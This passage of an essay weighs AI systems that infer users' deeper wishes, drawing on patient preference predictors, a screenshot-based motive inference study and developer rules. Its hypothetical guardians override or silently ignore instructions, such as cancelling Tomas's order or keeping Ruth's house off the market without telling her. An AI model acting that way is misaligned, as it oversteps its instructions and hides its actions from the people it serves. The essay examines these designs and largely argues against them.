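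These patients may have doubted that they could foresee what they would want in a crisis. They may also have wanted to spare their relatives from carrying out an instruction they hated, or have cared more about who decided than about the result. *Surrogate decision making* (Frey, Hertwig and Herzog, 2014) offers some support for the last explanation. People who imagined being patients were most satisfied with a surrogate they had chosen themselves, although the different ways of deciding were about equally accurate. In the calculation, choosing one's guardian may lower c without improving q.

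So people can knowingly authorize others to depart from their stated wishes. But they gave that permission for a time when they could no longer speak for themselves, and mostly to people they loved. Neither condition holds when Tomas's system cancels an order he gave that morning.

### Predicting patients' wishes with AI

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*, a statistical model to help surrogate decision-makers. Researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds and the treatments they would want. The model would then estimate an unconscious patient's wishes from the answers of people with similar characteristics, such as age, education and religion.

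Critics objected that such a prediction would not really be about the patient. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that decisions about someone's treatment should reflect that person's own values, not correlations with race, age or social class. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) responded by proposing a more individual version, a language model trained on the patient's own emails, blog posts, medical records and answers to questions about values. Doctors could consult this model as a sort of psychological twin of the patient.

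*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presented the first machine-learning predictor of patient preferences, using survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. The researchers included Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, two critics of the personalized version. The predictor's accuracy reached 70.6 percent, according to Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. That is about as accurate as a spouse, and a computer can make the prediction at any hour without the distress a spouse might feel.

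This is not a large advance, though. The surrogates answered different questions about different people, so a gap of two or three points means little. Accuracy also depends on how much people agree. If 65 percent of patients would refuse a treatment, a program that always guessed "refuse" would be right 65 percent of the time without using any information about individual patients. A better test would be how often the predictor is right about patients with unusual wishes, since they have the most to lose from being treated as typical.

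Earp and colleagues, who support personalized predictors, also cite a study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues in which a language model trained on interviews predicted people's attitudes with about 85 percent accuracy. The model matched about 69 percent of people's answers to a large social survey. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched about 81 percent of their own earlier answers. The 85 percent figure is the model's rate divided by theirs.

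People who contradict a fifth of their own answers within two weeks do not have perfectly fixed wishes for a machine to discover. A guardian therefore has some reason not to treat either Ruth's latest instruction or its own inference about her wishes as final.

When Earp and colleagues wrote about the personalized predictor, nobody had tested a complete version, and they admit that confirming its predictions in real cases may be impossible. An unconscious patient can't say whether a prediction is right, and she may die without waking. Even if she recovers, she may have changed so much that her opinion afterwards is poor evidence of what she wanted before. For the same reason, a person's later endorsement of anything a guardian does may be poor evidence that she wanted it at the time.

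All these tests count the patient's stated wish as the right answer, so they can measure how well an inference substitutes for a missing statement, but not whether an inference is better than the statement itself. A guardian that overrules Ruth on the grounds that it understands her better than she understands herself needs a different kind of evidence.

There is little evidence on whether the public would accept software that predicts patients' treatment preferences. Rid and Wendler thought that many patients would approve of it, but approving of software that helps relatives in an emergency is different from letting it decide. Earp and colleagues expected to publish findings on how accurate the software must be before patients and relatives would use it. Critics also wonder whether it would relieve relatives of a burden or give them a new reason to feel guilty when they disagreed with it.

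Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, argue that stated wishes should come before predicted ones, even if predictions become very accurate. They argue that a statement is more direct evidence of what a person wants, and, following the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, that an advance directive is also a decision. A woman who writes down that she refuses a ventilator has made a choice, and predicting her choice accurately doesn't give anyone the right to make it for her, just as a pollster who could predict her vote with 99 percent accuracy would have no right to cast it.

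Prediction can also help people state their wishes. Earp and colleagues mention a proposal by Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style to have the software draft an advance directive while the patient is still well. The patient would then correct and approve the draft, turning her inferred wishes into stated ones. The software's mistakes would show up while she could still fix them.

### Inferring motives from a screen

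Predictors of this kind are for people who can't speak, but researchers are also building systems that infer the motives of people who can. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an AI system take screenshots of people's computers for at least four days. A language model described what each person did, grouped the descriptions, and looked for motives that could explain the behavior. For example, a student who has a chatbot do her homework but also reads about research careers might want to learn and have taken on too much.

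Nine participants rated statements about themselves on a scale from −3 to 3. They found one system's inferences about their motives much more revealing than factual statements from an older one (1.17 compared with −0.37). They rated the inferences as slightly less accurate (1.30 compared with 1.72), but that difference could be due to chance. One person in a later test said a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach the same conclusion.

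This is impressive for four days of screenshots, but people can also find generic descriptions, such as horoscopes, revealing. Zhao and colleagues compared the inferences with plainer statements but not with inferences about other people. Many people would probably agree that they take on too many commitments or put off difficult tasks. Researchers could test how much the system had learned about a particular person by mixing in another participant's results and seeing whether the person could tell which were their own.

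In the second test, 12 other people rated 140 actions that an AI agent proposed to take for them. Half the proposals drew on inferred motives and half only on facts about the task. On a 7-point scale, participants rated the proposals based on inferred motives higher for meeting their underlying needs (4.60 compared with 3.84), and rated both kinds the same for immediate usefulness (4.87). For someone preparing a research presentation, the proposal based only on task facts was an outline, and the one based on inferred motives was a practice session with questions her committee might ask.

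Inferring motives can help a system think of things people want but wouldn't have requested. But participants could turn down every proposal, and none of the proposals involved overruling them. The study is good evidence that inference can be a source of suggestions, but it doesn't show whether people would accept a system ignoring their instructions because of what it had inferred.

The system also made mistakes. It noticed that one man spent time cooking with friends when he could have been doing research, and it treated this as a problem. He agreed that the two activities competed for his time but saw nothing wrong with that, though he had briefly wondered, "Is my life in disarray because I cook too much?" The system seems to have given research a large weight and friendship hardly any, much as Tomas's did with the restaurant. The man's reaction is a little worrying, because a confident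 inference can change how people see themselves. If he had cooked less afterwards, his behavior would have appeared to confirm the system's mistaken inference.

Another participant thought the system had misjudged her because it had observed her only during spring break. Ruth's system has the same problem if it began observing her in the first year after her husband's death.

### What developers ask of their models

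The companies that build the leading AI systems have written rules on how far a model should look beyond what a user asks for. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks its model Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to consider people's deeper goals and long-term well-being. Anthropic also treats paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful. When someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, it wants Claude to generally err on the side of their autonomy.

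Anthropic also appeals to extrapolated wishes when it considers it acceptable for people to rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. Someone who just wants a piece of code may be happy never to learn programming, but someone who has said she wants to improve her skills may not be. The extrapolated wish limits the kinds of reliance Claude should encourage, but doesn't authorize Claude to overrule anyone.

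OpenAI takes a similar approach in the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, the rules for its models. If a conversation seems likely to conflict seriously with a user's long-term goals, the model should mention this briefly and respectfully, then respect the user's decision once they understand the concern. By default, it should not volunteer comments on people's personal habits. Under both sets of rules, Tomas's system should warn him about the restaurant and then place the order.

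These rules describe what the companies want, and their products may behave differently, as OpenAI's unannounced safety router did.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written partly by employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, goes further and argues that AI should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. It distinguishes "consented guidance," in which users authorize a system to hold them to their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition," in which someone else sets the goals. Under its proposal, one person could choose a system that simply follows instructions, and another could choose one that pushes her to develop.

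That flexibility suits what people say they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analyzed short written answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries about how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, but only 49 percent mentioned it. Some people asked for guardrails, while others objected to them. Many distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do if someone asks.

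The answers averaged 40 words and came from English-speaking online workers, so they reflect what was on people's minds more than their settled views. Two people who sorted the same answers into categories agreed only moderately. Still, a guardian that applied one inferred standard to everyone would evidently go against many people's wishes.

### Four ways to act on an inference

Ruth's system could act on its inference about the house in at least four ways.

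| Design | What the system does | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Ask first | Mentions the canceled viewings and the trees, and asks whether she still wants to sell | Ruth |
| Act with a veto | Pauses the sale, tells her, and resumes if she objects | Ruth, if she responds |
| Act under advance authorization | Delays the sale for 30 days because she once told it to do so if she seemed to hesitate | Ruth, in advance |
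| Act silently | Keeps the house off the market and says nothing | The system |

Asking first has the best support when the person can answer and there is time to ask. It lets the system check its inference with someone who knows things it can't observe. Perhaps Ruth canceled the viewings because she had the flu, and planted the trees because the estate agent said they would help the sale. Asking also leaves her in control of the outcome, which should protect her against helplessness. This is consistent with the finding that people appreciate a recommendation on a hard decision that remains theirs.

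Asking does have drawbacks. People found an unrequested offer about as threatening as unrequested action, so asking may not spare Ruth's feelings. Confident people also listen less to a system that comments on everything. A guardian that asked about every inference would be unbearable, and many inferences are too trivial to discuss. Milli and colleagues mention software from around 1970, called Do What I Mean, that automatically corrected programmers' errors. Phones now do the same with spelling, and few people want to discuss each typo, but they can see the correction and undo it.

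Acting on an inferred wish therefore seems reasonable in small, reversible matters if the person can veto the action. According to Funer and Hempeler, Rid and Wendler imagined that their predictor's output could start a discussion, serve as a weak default that stands unless the surrogate objects, or serve as a strong default that the surrogate can override only with a compelling reason. Ruth's veto is like the weak default. If she had to convince the system before it would resume the sale, its decision would be a strong default, and her control would depend on how often her arguments succeeded.

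A veto is risky because it counts silence as agreement. Irena would veto everything on principle, but Tomas, who no longer opens his bank statements, would veto nothing, and his system could take that as proof that it understood him perfectly. A veto is also useless if it comes after an action that can't be undone. Ruth can still sell her house if the system pauses the sale, but if it had sold a house she had told it to keep, she couldn't have reversed the sale by objecting.

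Advance authorization has the most encouraging evidence as a basis for overriding someone's current instruction. Many people with bipolar disorder support self-binding directives, and the patients who gave relatives leeway had also decided beforehand to let someone depart from what they had said. In the calculation about Tomas, if his permission reduces c from 0.5 to 0.2, overruling him changes from a loss of 3 points to a gain of nearly 5, even though the system is no more accurate.

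Most of this evidence comes from people facing illness or incapacity, so it is unclear whether healthy adults would still feel in charge when a system used an old permission against them in an ordinary disagreement. They would have to accept much less under a narrow rule with an expiration date, like Ruth's 30-day delay, than under a general permission for the system to act on whatever it thinks they really want.

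Acting silently could still leave c above zero. Ruth can't resent an override she doesn't know about, but she would notice that her house wasn't selling. She might conclude that nobody wanted it, lower the price, and worry about money, because her instructions had stopped working for reasons she couldn't see. If she found out, she might stop trusting the system altogether.

If the system doesn't disclose its inferences, people also can't correct them. The robots in Milli and colleagues' simulations improved because people kept giving them orders. Ruth can't say "No, I really do want to sell" if the system hasn't told her it inferred otherwise, so a mistaken inference could last for years.

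No experiment has compared all four designs, and none has tested any of them with a system that actually knew better than the people it served. The ranking could change with experience. After 500 correct guesses, Ruth might find the questions tiresome and tell the system to stop asking. That would be a new authorization, which she could give for groceries but not for the house.

The case is harder if the system asks and Ruth listens to everything it has noticed, thinks it over for a month, and still says "sell." Under any of the first three designs, the house goes on the market. A system that refused would have to be confident that it was right about what she wanted and that overruling her would harm her less than selling by mistake. It could learn something about the harm of being overruled from other widows, but Ruth knows more about how it would affect her than anyone else does, and she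 has told the system to sell.
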